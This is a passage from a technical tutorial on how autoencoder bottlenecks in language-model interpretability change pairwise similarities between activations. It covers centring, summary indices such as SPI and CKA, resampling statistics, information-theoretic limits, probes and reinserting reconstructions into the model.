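A scatter plot can show each pair as a point, with similarity before encoding on the horizontal axis and similarity after encoding on the vertical axis. The colour of a point shows which group the pair belongs to. If encoding doesn't change the similarities, the points lie on the diagonal.

For raw cosines, the diagonal is the wrong standard even for an ideal decoder. Suppose a bottleneck keeps the same fraction f of every kind of difference between inputs, so that f is the FVE. Two activations of length 1 with cosine s have a dot product of m from the common part and s − m from everything else. After the round trip, the dot product is m + f(s − m), and each reconstruction has squared length c² = m + f(1 − m). The new cosine is therefore

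s′ = [m + f(s − m)] / c² = (f/c²)s + m(1 − f)/c².

With m = 0.40 and f = 0.7, this is a line with slope 0.85 and intercept 0.15. It passes through (0.40, 0.49), which is the average random pair, and (1, 1).

Centring makes m zero and c² equal to f, so the line becomes s′ = s. If an autoencoder loses everything evenly, the points in the centred plot lie on the diagonal, apart from scatter. Pairs above the diagonal differ mostly in what the bottleneck dropped, while those below it are similar mostly in what it dropped.

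It helps to fit a slope and an intercept to the centred plot, first for all the pairs and then within each group, because a single line through every group can show little change when a rise in one group balances a fall in another. Random decoder error pulls centred cosines toward zero, so it can produce a slope below 1 on its own.

### What each summary measure misses

The squared-change index that Gupta and colleagues used for sentences is called the structure preservation index:

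SPI = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − S′ᵢⱼ)².

A value of 0 means that no pair changed. The square root of the index gives the typical size of a change, which is easier to picture. For example, an index of 0.0049 corresponds to a typical change of 0.07. The index loses the sign of each change. It also gives every pair equal weight, and almost all pairs are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 sentences form 500 same-topic pairs, and a bottleneck merges each pair, raising its centred cosine from 0.60 to 1. If the other 499,000 pairs don't change, the index is only 0.00016. Computing the index separately for same-topic pairs and other pairs solves the weighting problem.

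Their similarity accumulation index is the average match similarity:

SAI = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ),

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of activation xᵢ. It ignores relations between inputs altogether, and on raw vectors the common part inflates it. If activations have length 1, a decoder that returns the mean for every input scores √m. That is 0.63 when m is 0.40 and 0.92 when m is 0.85, even though the reconstructions are all identical.

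Rank correlation measures whether the pairs stay in the same order. To compute it, we rank the n(n − 1)/2 cosines within each table and correlate the two sets of ranks. A harmless rise in the cosines that preserves their order doesn't affect the result, which is an advantage over SPI. But two vectors can merge without changing their pair's rank. In the earlier table of ferry and tomato sentences, the cosine between the two ferry sentences rose from 0.80 to 0.97, yet the rank correlation is 1 because they were already the most similar pair.

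Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with dot products of centred vectors. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of activations i and j after centring, and K′ᵢⱼ is the dot product of their centred reconstructions, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine between two tables of dot products, one for the original vectors and one for their reconstructions, with each table read as one long list. Rotating or rescaling all the reconstructions together doesn't change it, so CKA can be high even when the reconstructions are far from the originals. It also weights high-variance directions very heavily. When an autoencoder keeps some principal directions and drops the others, CKA is the square root of the kept directions' summed squared variances divided by the same sum over all directions. Suppose one direction has variance 10 and 100 others have variance 0.1 each. An autoencoder that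 keeps only the first loses half the total variance, so its FVE is 0.5, but its CKA is √(100/101), or 0.995.

Nearest-match retrieval tests whether a reconstruction can still be traced to its source. The test ranks a pool of original activations by their cosine with the reconstruction and records how often the correct one comes first, or in the top ten. Using pools of 500 random activations from the same layer, *exploring generalization in nla s* found the correct activation in the top ten more than 40 per cent of the time from layer 10 to layer 25, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

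The result depends on which other texts are in the pool. With 500 unrelated texts, a code that holds only the topic could be enough to pick out the right one every time. Adding the other member of each minimal pair makes the test harder, because if the code has lost the fact that differs, the right sentence ranks above its partner only half the time.

Effective rank counts roughly how many directions the vectors spread over. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal direction i, one common definition is

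effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 10 when ten directions have equal variance, and 1 when all the variance is in a single direction. The four toy activations have an effective rank of 2, which falls to 1 after a bottleneck that keeps only the first number. A fall shows that the reconstructions vary in fewer ways, but not which ways disappeared. Random decoder error can hide the fall by adding variance in new directions. If one huge coordinate holds most of the variance, the effective rank starts close to 1 and can hardly fall. The measurements before and after should use the same number of inputs, because n centred vectors can't vary along more than n − 1 directions.

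### Converting match similarity into variance explained

Papers often report either match similarity or FVE, and the two are easy to confuse. When all vectors have length 1, the mean squared error is 2(1 − c), where c is the average match similarity, and the variance is 1 − m. Therefore

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c)/(1 − m).

A match similarity of 0.8 gives an FVE of 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.60 if m is 0, but 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.33 if m is 0.4. The same match similarity represents a much worse reconstruction when m is 0.4, because the common part alone makes all activations fairly similar to each other. At m = 0.85, FVE is positive only if c exceeds 0.925. Match similarities from different models or layers therefore can't be compared without knowing m.

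This formula assumes that the reconstructions also have length 1, as in the work of Blasi Núñez and colleagues. An ideal decoder's raw outputs are shorter and obey the earlier rule c² = m + FVE × (1 − m), which gives an FVE of 0.40 for c = 0.8 and m = 0.4. Stretching these outputs to length 1 adds squared error, which lowers the FVE to 0.33.

Predicting pair similarities from a published FVE requires knowing whether the reconstructions were rescaled. If they were, the predicted average raw cosine of random pairs is m/c², where c = 1 − (1 − FVE)(1 − m)/2. Both m and the variance have to come from the same activations as the FVE.

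### Floors, repeats and the ideal decoder

Mismatched reconstructions provide a floor for match similarity. Pair each activation with the reconstruction of some other input, and average the cosines. Dingeto then rescales the match similarity as

score = (cos − floor)/(1 − floor),

which is 0 for a reconstruction no better than a mismatched one and 1 for a perfect one. On centred vectors from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the floor was −0.001 and the score 0.84. For an ideal decoder whose centred vectors have roughly equal lengths before encoding, and again after it, the centred match similarity is √FVE, so 0.84 would correspond to an FVE of about 0.71.

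Raw vectors have a higher floor. If c is 0.8 and m is 0.4, an ideal decoder's mismatched reconstructions have an average cosine of m/c = 0.5 with the activations, so the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Mismatched inputs have to be unrelated. In a control for a different test, Dingeto first paired each item with the next row of the dataset and got a result of 0.163, clearly above chance. Neighbouring rows often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Pairing each item with the row half the dataset away brought the result down to chance. Related pairs are useful for measuring how much similarity comes from the gist alone, which can be done by pairing each activation with the reconstruction of its same-topic partner. Any further similarity between an activation and its own reconstruction must come from details.

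The spread of the mismatched cosines matters as well as their average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to its activations. To set a cutoff for large negative cosines, the paper also compares vectors from different tokens, whose cosines have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The cutoff of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations below the mean. If the vectors pointed in evenly distributed random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be only 0.016. Assuming this would make chance cosines seem about twice as many standard deviations from the mean as they are.

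When encoding is random, as in an NLA, the same activation should go through several round trips. Blasi Núñez and colleagues usually sample four descriptions for each vector. The average cosine between reconstructions of one activation, called the repeat similarity, is the natural ceiling for pair similarity. Suppose two reconstructions of the nine o'clock ferry have a cosine of 0.90, and a nine o'clock reconstruction and a ten o'clock reconstruction also have a cosine of 0.90. The round trip has then not separated the two hours, even though 0.90 is well below 1.

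Random variation between descriptions lowers pair similarities, just as random decoder error does. Repeats also allow an approximate correction for this variation, which divides the average similarity of a pair by the square root of the product of the two inputs' repeat similarities. If both repeat similarities are 0.90, a measured pair similarity of 0.72 becomes 0.80. The correction works best when the reconstructions have similar lengths and the repeat similarities are well above zero.

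Dingeto avoided the randomness by using greedy decoding, where the encoder always writes the most probable next token. This makes results repeatable, but it tests only one of the many descriptions the encoder could write for an activation.

The last control compares the results with the ideal-decoder prediction. For random pairs, the prediction is m/c² for the raw average after encoding and near 0 for the centred average. For the other groups, it is the line for even loss on the plot. A more realistic comparison puts the same pairs through PCA, fitted to separate activations with the number of directions that matches the autoencoder's FVE. Any remaining difference between the PCA and autoencoder results shows how the autoencoder's losses differ from those of dropping low-variance directions.

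### Two statistical traps

If you compute S first and then study the most similar pairs, those pairs will usually become less similar after encoding, even if the autoencoder has no systematic effect on similarity. This is regression to the mean: a pair ranks highly partly because of features that the round trip preserves and partly because of accidental similarities that it doesn't, and on average only the similarity from the preserved features remains.

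Suppose centred cosines are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, both before and after encoding, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The top 1 per cent of pairs before encoding average 0.27, and the same pairs average 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.16 afterwards. Other pairs have moved up to take their places and the overall distribution is the same, even though the drop looks like a large loss of similarity.

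Choosing the pairs that are most similar *after* encoding creates the opposite illusion, that the autoencoder made them more similar. Their cosines average 0.27 after encoding but only 0.16 before. A search for "merged" pairs in the reconstructions will always find some. Choosing pairs by their text avoids the problem, as long as the choice doesn't depend on either set of cosines. If the cosines have to guide the search, a researcher can form a hypothesis on one set of texts, such as "the code loses clock times", and test it on fresh texts.

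The same effect makes the slope of the plot harder to interpret. In this example, the fitted line has a slope of 0.6 even though the spread of similarities hasn't changed. Reporting the slope together with the standard deviation of the cosines before and after the bottleneck helps distinguish a general contraction from scatter.

The other mistake is treating pairs as independent. 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs, but a single badly reconstructed input affects 199 of them. Suppose the change in each pair is the sum of a random effect from each of its two inputs and one from the pair itself, all independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual formula for independent data gives a standard error of 0.0006 for the average change. The true standard error is about 0.007, more than ten times larger, because the variation in the average comes mainly from the 200 input effects.

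The remedy is to resample inputs rather than pairs. Each round draws 200 inputs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the tables from those inputs and recomputes the summary. It leaves out pairs made of two copies of the same input, since their cosine of 1 would be meaningless. After a few thousand rounds, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. If the inputs come in families or several come from one document, each round should draw whole families or documents.

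Tuomi resampled 39 documents 2,000 times in this way. Removing the mean direction at layer 14 changed Phi-2's predictions by 0.27, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.40. Rerunning the calculation on the same documents changed the results by only about 1 per cent, so repeating a measurement on the same inputs can make it look much more precise than it is.

A permutation test checks whether two similarity tables agree more than chance would allow. It repeatedly shuffles the input labels of S′, moving each row together with its matching column, and recomputes the rank correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real labels do. Shuffling individual cells instead would break up the rows and wrongly treat the pairs as independent. A very small p-value shows only that some structure survives, and a code that holds nothing but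 the topic could easily produce one.

### A worked table

The results below are for an invented autoencoder with deterministic encoding, tested on 200 families of sentences like those about the ferry. The average match similarity is 0.91 and the FVE is 0.70. The last column gives the change in centred similarity, with a 95 per cent interval from resampling families.

| Pair | Raw before | Raw after | Centred before | Centred after | Centred change |
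|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Same topic, different details | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.86 | +0.26 (0.22 to 0.30) |
| Same details, different topic | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.26 (−0.30 to −0.22) |
| Minimal, hour changed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) |
| Minimal, city changed | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 (−0.06 to −0.02) |

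The raw similarity of the random pairs rises by 0.09. This rise matches the one expected under the ideal-decoder rule for an FVE of 0.70 and disappears after centring, so it is not evidence that unrelated inputs have become harder to tell apart.

The next two rows show that the autoencoder lost more of the details than of the topic. Inputs with the same topic moved closer together and inputs with the same details moved apart, whereas the centred averages would have stayed at 0.60 and 0.40 if both had been lost in equal proportion. These rows can't be used to tell which details were affected, because every pair in them shares or changes all four details at once.

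The minimal pairs show which details survive the bottleneck. Sentences that differ only in the hour have identical reconstructions, so the hour has been lost. Sentences that differ only in the city have moved slightly further apart, because the city survives and makes up more of a vector that has lost other details. Averaging the two minimal-pair rows would give a rise in similarity from 0.90 to 0.93 and hide both changes.

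The numbers come from the earlier model of a common part, a topic and details. The details here are four facts (city, pier, hour and price), each with a squared length of 0.06. The autoencoder keeps the topic and the city but drops the other three facts. Retrieval would give the same reading if the pool contained the minimal partners. The right sentence would always rank above a partner with a different city, but would only tie with one that had a different hour. In a pool of unrelated sentences, the right sentence would always rank first.

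The overall structure preservation index would be much less informative. On raw cosines it would be about 0.008, nearly all from the harmless rise among random pairs. On centred cosines it would be below 0.001, although three of the four facts are missing from every reconstruction. The table can't show whether they are also missing from the code, since a decoder that failed to use the hour would produce the same results.

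## Telling lost information from other causes of rising similarity

When two clearly different activations turn into similar reconstructions, the code may have lost what distinguished them. The decoder may also have added the same vector to both, or shrunk their difference without erasing it. Cosine similarity measures the difference between two vectors relative to what they share, but information survives as long as that difference is still detectable, however small. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated or invented.

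### Similarity can rise with nothing lost

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Dividing each vector's second number by ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98. Multiplying the second numbers by ten still recovers the original vectors exactly.

The same thing can happen inside a working network. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied a reversible linear map to the hidden vectors of small image classifiers and built the inverse map into the next layer's weights, so that the two cancelled. In a network for reading handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, the average change was 0.05. When Cain used a map that stretched some directions 20 times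 as much as others, over a third of the pictures got a new nearest neighbour, and the predictions were still identical.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that for some linear models this freedom makes the cosines between learned vectors arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues in reply that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the angles free, and that keeping the vectors at length 1 during training removes this freedom. In autoencoders, the problem mostly affects the codes. An encoder can shrink one code number tenfold if the decoder multiplies it by ten, so cosines between codes have no fixed meaning. Reconstructions have much less freedom, because training compares them directly with the activations. In the toy example, shrinking the reconstruction's second number tenfold would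 add 0.81 to each vector's squared error.

Whether a rescaling is harmless depends on what comes after it. Suppose a later step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the second number, and someone uses that number's sign to guess which vector it came from. The guess is wrong about 0.04 per cent of the time without the shrinking and 37 per cent of the time with it. Multiplying by ten no longer helps, because it enlarges the noise as well. If the noise had come before the shrinking, the shrinking would not have changed the error rate. Rounding can be just as damaging, since both shrunken vectors become (1, 0) when rounded to the nearest whole number.

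### Five causes and how to separate them

| Cause | What the similarities do | Test | Anything lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller varying part | Raw cosines of unrelated pairs rise, centred ones stay near 0 | Centre both sets: the means agree, but distances have shrunk | Perhaps |
| Content dropped | Centred cosines rise for pairs with the same gist and fall for pairs that shared only the dropped content | Minimal pairs and fresh probes | Yes |
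| Constant added | Raw cosines rise, distances stay the same | Subtract the reconstructions' own mean | No |
| Noise removed | Centred cosines move away from 0 | Compare several wordings of the same facts | Only the noise |
| Reversible rescaling | Raw and centred cosines can both change | Fit a map from the reconstructions back to the activations | No |

**A smaller varying part.** Similarity rises even with an ideal decoder, because all activations share a common part and the part that varies shrinks. Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem, because every stimulus in an experiment may trigger some of the same activity. In *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) simulated activity patterns in which the shared component had four times the variance of the specific one. Without measurement noise, two otherwise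 unrelated patterns would then have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8.

Centring removes this rise only if the mean is accurate. Diedrichsen and colleagues point out that subtracting a noisy estimate of the common pattern adds the same error to every vector, which makes the vectors falsely similar. If the mean is estimated from N separate inputs, unrelated activation vectors have a centred cosine of about 1/(N + 1), which is 0.05 for 20 inputs and 0.001 for 1,000.

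When a bottleneck drops a detail, as in the earlier ferry examples, centred similarity rises between inputs that differ only in that detail and falls between inputs that share only that detail. None of the other listed causes has to produce both changes, although uneven rescaling can.

**An added constant.** Suppose activations have length 1 and unrelated pairs have an average cosine of 0.40. A decoder reproduces each activation perfectly but adds the same vector to all of them. This vector is at right angles to every activation and has a squared length of 0.5. The average cosine of unrelated pairs rises to 0.90/1.50 = 0.60, and a cosine of 0.76 rises to 0.84. FVE falls to 0.17, so the autoencoder looks bad by both measures. However, subtracting the reconstructions' own mean restores every centred cosine, as it did for the earlier decoder that added 1 to both toy numbers.

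**Removed noise.** Yu and Príncipe describe the output of an autoencoder as usually a noise-reduced version of its input. Since random noise pulls centred similarities towards zero, removing it pushes them back out. Diedrichsen and colleagues give a formula for this. For two patterns with variance 1 and a true correlation of ρ, each averaged over n noisy measurements, the expected correlation is

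ρ / (1 + noise variance/n).

With a noise variance of 10 and five measurements, a true correlation of 0.8 is measured as 0.27, and a true correlation of −0.2 as −0.07. Removing the noise restores both values. A true correlation of 0 stays at 0 with or without the noise, so noise removal can't explain why pairs with centred cosines near zero have become similar.

What counts as noise is less obvious in a language model. Running the same text twice gives the same activation, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement error to remove. Some variation may still be irrelevant to a particular question, as the phrasing of a timetable is when the question is about the hour. To check whether the autoencoder removed only that variation, a researcher can write the nine o'clock and ten o'clock sentences in several wordings each and compare their activations before and after reconstruction. If the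 different wordings become more similar while the two hours stay distinct, the reconstruction represents the hour with less irrelevant variation than the original. If the two hours also become indistinguishable, the autoencoder has lost the hour along with the phrasing. A researcher who cares about phrasing would count both results as a loss.

Similarity can also rise because the autoencoder rescaled the activations in a way that can be reversed. You can test for this by fitting an affine map (a matrix plus a fixed offset) from the reconstructions to the activations on some of the inputs, then applying it to the rest. If the map recovers the differences between activations on the new inputs, the autoencoder had only moved or rescaled them. Only results on new inputs count, because for vectors of 4,096 numbers the matrix has nearly 17 million entries and can fit a small sample perfectly by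 accident.

Dingeto used such a map on a model that was still training. Probes fitted to its earlier activations fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map between paired old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift, so training had stretched the activations as well as rotated them.

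Cain suggests using whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, as a fixed reference. Whitening the activations and the reconstructions separately removes the effect of any reversible linear map between them, except for a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. But this has the same drawback as standardising the reconstructions by their own spread, so a fitted map is usually safer.

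### The same histogram with the wrong matches

Information can also disappear while the distribution of similarities stays the same. Suppose the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs the three earlier sentences about the Oslo ferry (1), the Bergen ferry (2) and tomatoes (3), but a programming error shifts the results by one row. Sentence 1 then gets the reconstruction of 2, sentence 2 gets that of 3, and sentence 3 gets that of 1.

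| Pair | Before | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The same three cosines appear in both columns, so their average, spread and histogram don't change. Neither does effective rank. But the two ferry sentences now look unrelated, and the one about the Oslo ferry looks similar to a sentence about tomatoes. If a decoder assigned its outputs to inputs at random, the reconstructions would carry no information about the inputs, and the histogram wouldn't show it. With many inputs, FVE would be about −1, because the squared distance between two unrelated activations averages twice the variance.

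Each pair's similarity therefore has to be compared before and after encoding, but this comparison doesn't replace match similarity. If a decoder reproduced every centred activation exactly but with its sign reversed, all centred pair similarities would be unchanged and every centred match similarity would be −1. No information would be lost, but a model that received these vectors in place of its own activations would probably fail badly.

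### What the data processing inequality permits

An autoencoder is a chain of steps. A property of the input, such as the ferry's hour, affects the activation. The encoder computes the code from the activation alone, and the decoder computes the reconstruction from the code alone. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no step in such a chain can increase it:

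I(property; activation) ≥ I(property; code) ≥ I(property; reconstruction).

If the reconstructions for prompts about nine o'clock and ten o'clock ferries differ reliably, then both the code and the activation contained the hour. If two inputs always get the same code, no decoder can restore the difference between them. Both conclusions depend on the encoder receiving only the activation. An encoder that also received the prompt might encode an hour that the activation didn't contain.

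The inequality allows information to stay the same at every step and doesn't involve cosines, so it can't show that a rise in similarity means information was lost. A reversible map, for example, preserves all the mutual information, however much it changes the angles between vectors.

A property can also be missing from the reconstruction but present in the code. Tapia and Estévez (2020), in *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders*, argue that when the encoder and decoder are jointly optimal and the bottleneck is small, only the encoder loses information, and the decoder passes on everything in the code. With a worse encoder, even an ideal decoder can lose information. Suppose an activation holds two facts, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the code records only whether they match. For "match", the ideal decoder returns the average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For "differ", it returns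 the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the reconstruction loses the one bit of information in the code.

The example also shows how an encoder can make a property easier to read without adding information. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a cutoff. When applied to the activation, it can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations as matching or differing, which is 75 per cent accuracy. It can reach 100 per cent on the code, although the activation already determined the answer.

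*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same point with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message contains everything in the plain text, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from it. The paper defines usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that a limited set of predictors can achieve, so decrypting a message increases its usable information. The original inequality still holds because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

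This matters most for text bottlenecks, where the encoder is a whole language model. Given an activation that represents Oslo, the encoder could infer that the ferry is in Norway and include that in its text. A simple probe might then decode the country more easily from the reconstruction than from the original activation, but that would not show that the model under study had inferred the country.

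Estimating mutual information directly is rarely a practical way to tell whether information was lost. Tapia and Estévez note that when a network computes its layers deterministically from continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite for almost any choice of weights. Researchers therefore sort the values into bins or add noise, and the estimate depends on the bin size or the amount of noise. In the earlier toy example with noise, the sign of the second number carries almost 1 bit before shrinking and only 0.05 bits after. Lee and Jo (2021), in *Information Flows of Diverse Autoencoders*, report that a popular estimator sometimes gives estimates that violate the data processing inequality, because it is sensitive to differences in scale between layers. Lee and Jo avoided this in most of their networks by using units with bounded outputs.

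### Fresh probes on activations and reconstructions

Probes are a more practical check. A researcher can train one probe to read a property from the activations and a second, of the same type and on the same inputs, to read it from the reconstructions, then test both on new families of sentences. Testing the first probe on the reconstructions without retraining it also helps. If the first probe fails on the reconstructions but the second succeeds, the property has moved or changed scale. If both fail, the property is either gone or unreadable by that type of probe. A third probe, trained on the code, can show whether the encoder or the decoder caused the failure.

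Dingeto found a case of real information loss this way. Training a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed facts that probes could previously read, and freshly trained probes were less accurate too. The model's ability to predict text didn't change, so testing that alone would not have revealed the loss.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) connects pairwise similarities to ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Two sets of vectors give the same ridge predictions for every possible target exactly when all their pairwise dot products are equal. For vectors of length 1, dot products are cosines, so if the table of cosines is unchanged, refitted ridge probes would make the same predictions for the inputs in the table. For imperfect matches, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*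 (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures the average agreement between the best linear probes on two sets of vectors, taken over many possible targets.

An average over probe targets can hide damage to the one that matters. Deshpande constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error, equally sparse codes and the same average damage to probes, but each damages a property that the other preserves. To test how much probe damage can vary at similar reconstruction error in a real model, Deshpande trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for changing probe predictions. Compared with ordinary sparse autoencoders, these reduced the disagreement between probes on activations and probes on reconstructions by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent. Reconstruction error fell by less than half a per cent, so FVE would have been nearly the same for both kinds. The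 gain varied across targets, and some random targets became harder to read.

The penalty in a ridge probe can make a harmless rescaling look like lost information. A probe with penalty λ recovers a fraction v/(v + λ) of a signal along a direction with variance v. If λ is 0.01, shrinking the activations tenfold along a direction reduces v from 1 to 0.01 and the recovered fraction from 0.99 to 0.50. Choosing the penalty separately for each set of vectors, using validation inputs, reduces this problem.

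*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different under a rigid probe and identical under a more flexible one. When a linear probe fails, it is worth trying a small neural network before concluding that the property is gone. The network has to be run on the activations too, because otherwise the comparison would be between probes rather than vectors.

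### Telling minimal pairs apart

A probe needs many labelled examples, and it may succeed by using something that is only correlated with the property. Minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the property, avoid both problems. For each pair, one can subtract one activation from the other, do the same with the reconstructions, and take the dot product of the two differences. A positive result means that the reconstructions differ in roughly the same direction as the original activations. Any constant the decoder adds cancels in the subtraction, and shrinking all differences equally doesn't change the sign.

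If the code has lost the property and the encoding is deterministic, the difference between the reconstructions is zero. If the encoding is random, the difference points in a random direction, and about half the dot products are positive. With 200 independent pairs, the standard error of that percentage is 3.5 points, so 60 per cent positive would be good evidence that the code keeps some information about the property. With 35 pairs, the standard error is 8.5 points, and the same result would be weak evidence.

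Random encoding also makes distances misleading, because two reconstructions differ even when the code can't distinguish their inputs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a correction that brain-imaging researchers use for noisy measurements. Applying it to a text bottleneck requires sampling two descriptions of each input. The first description of each input gives one difference vector between the reconstructions, and the second gives another. The dot product of these two vectors estimates the true squared distance. Suppose the hour is lost, and each reconstruction varies around the same average by a random vector with squared length 0.1. The ordinary squared distance then averages 0.2, which could be mistaken for a surviving difference, while the corrected estimate averages 0.

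An autoencoder can pass easier tests and still fail to discriminate between near matches. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept each activation fixed and varied the description. The NLA's decoder turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the activation won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2 per cent of the time against versions in which a language model had changed a single claim. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than guessing.

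The decoder might respond only to the exact wording it learned in training, so Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. Rewording lowered similarity by only 2.1 per cent as much as swapping in another conversation's description did, so the decoder did not depend on exact wording. A more serious problem is that the test assumes the NLA's own description is true. If the original claim was already wrong, there is no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than the rival claim. The result therefore shows that the reconstruction depends little on single claims, but it is weaker evidence about whether true claims were available to the encoder.

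### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Probes show what a researcher can read from a reconstruction. To find out whether the model can use it, one replaces the activation at some layer with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and compares the predictions. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the three usual measures:

- the increase in cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprise at the actual next token;
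- the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones;
- the loss recovered, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero.

Suppose the cross-entropy is 3.0 nats normally, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. The loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 95 per cent. This percentage is high mainly because zeros increase the cross-entropy so much. The reconstruction still increases it by 0.4 nats, which means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by a third.

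KL divergence can be higher even when a reconstruction improves the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents a sparse autoencoder whose reconstructions improved next-token predictions, despite having nearly twice the error of a standard one and over four times the KL divergence. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction. Because KL divergence rises with any departure from the original model's predictions, including an improvement, it should be read together with cross-entropy.

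Averages over ordinary text are also too coarse to show the loss of one fact, since few tokens depend on when a ferry leaves. A better test uses a minimal pair and a prompt that requires the fact, such as the ferry sentence followed by "So the ferry leaves at". If the model answers correctly for both hours with its own activations but gives the same answer for both with the reconstructions, it can no longer use the hour. The reconstructions have to replace the activations at every position from the hour onwards, because later layers could otherwise get the hour from an original activation.

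Success in this test is strong evidence that the fact survived. Failure is harder to interpret because the model's layers learned to read activations in one particular arrangement, and they may fail on a rotated or rescaled version that a fresh probe could read perfectly. The two tests disagreed for Deshpande's autoencoders. Compared with ordinary autoencoders, they preserved more for refitted probes and did about as well on natural text, but the model did worse on a task that required choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

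Stitching, which trains a small map to adjust the reconstructions before they enter the model, can separate the two explanations. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a deterministic map can't add information that its input lacks. If the model starts giving the right hour on new sentences, the hour must have been in the reconstructions. They also argue that two representations are equivalent only if stitching works in both directions. For an autoencoder, stitching from activation to reconstruction always works because the autoencoder is itself the map, so only stitching from reconstruction to activation is informative.

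## What happens in narrow and sparse autoencoders

Few researchers have measured the similarity between pairs of vectors on both sides of a bottleneck. The closest precedent is from Gupta and colleagues, who did this in 2014 for Bible sentences and a narrow autoencoder. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), most of the evidence concerns single vectors or the model's predictions, so we have to partly calculate what it implies for pairs. As before, numbers without a named source are calculated or invented.

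### Bible sentences in a narrowing bottleneck

Gupta and colleagues reduced each sentence to its word stems and discarded rare and very short ones, which left a vocabulary of 3,100 stems. They built two autoencoders, one that modelled only whether a stem was present and one that modelled how often it occurred. Both passed a sentence through layers of 500, 250 and 250 units to a code of 40 numbers, then reconstructed the input from that code. The training set had 25,122 sentences and the test set had 995.

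Training began with a rough pass, one layer at a time, followed by fine-tuning of the whole network. The table gives the square root of the structure preservation index.

| Autoencoder | Stage | Typical change in pair similarity | Average match similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | Rough | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Word presence | Fine-tuned | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Word counts | Rough | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Word counts | Fine-tuned | 0.07 | 0.58 |

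The index doesn't show whether similarities rose or fell, but the 0.85 must come almost entirely from rises. The inputs and outputs contain no negative numbers, so every cosine lies between 0 and 1. Two random Bible sentences share few words, so their similarity starts low and can only change that much by going up. The roughly trained network was probably returning much the same list of words for every sentence.

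After fine-tuning, the word-count network preserved pair similarities well on average, although more than half of its reconstructions had a cosine of 0.6 or less with their originals. Unrelated pairs dominate that average, so it can hide large changes in a few pairs. The best index value, 0.0035, would also result if 99 per cent of pairs didn't change at all and the other 1 per cent changed by 0.59. If that 1 per cent were the pairs of closely related sentences, the autoencoder would have ruined the similarities that matter most.

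When Gupta and colleagues narrowed the word-presence network, the index bent sharply at a width of about 40 numbers. They found this critical size by comparing the slopes on either side of each width and choosing the width where the slope changed most. If there were several candidates, they chose the largest.

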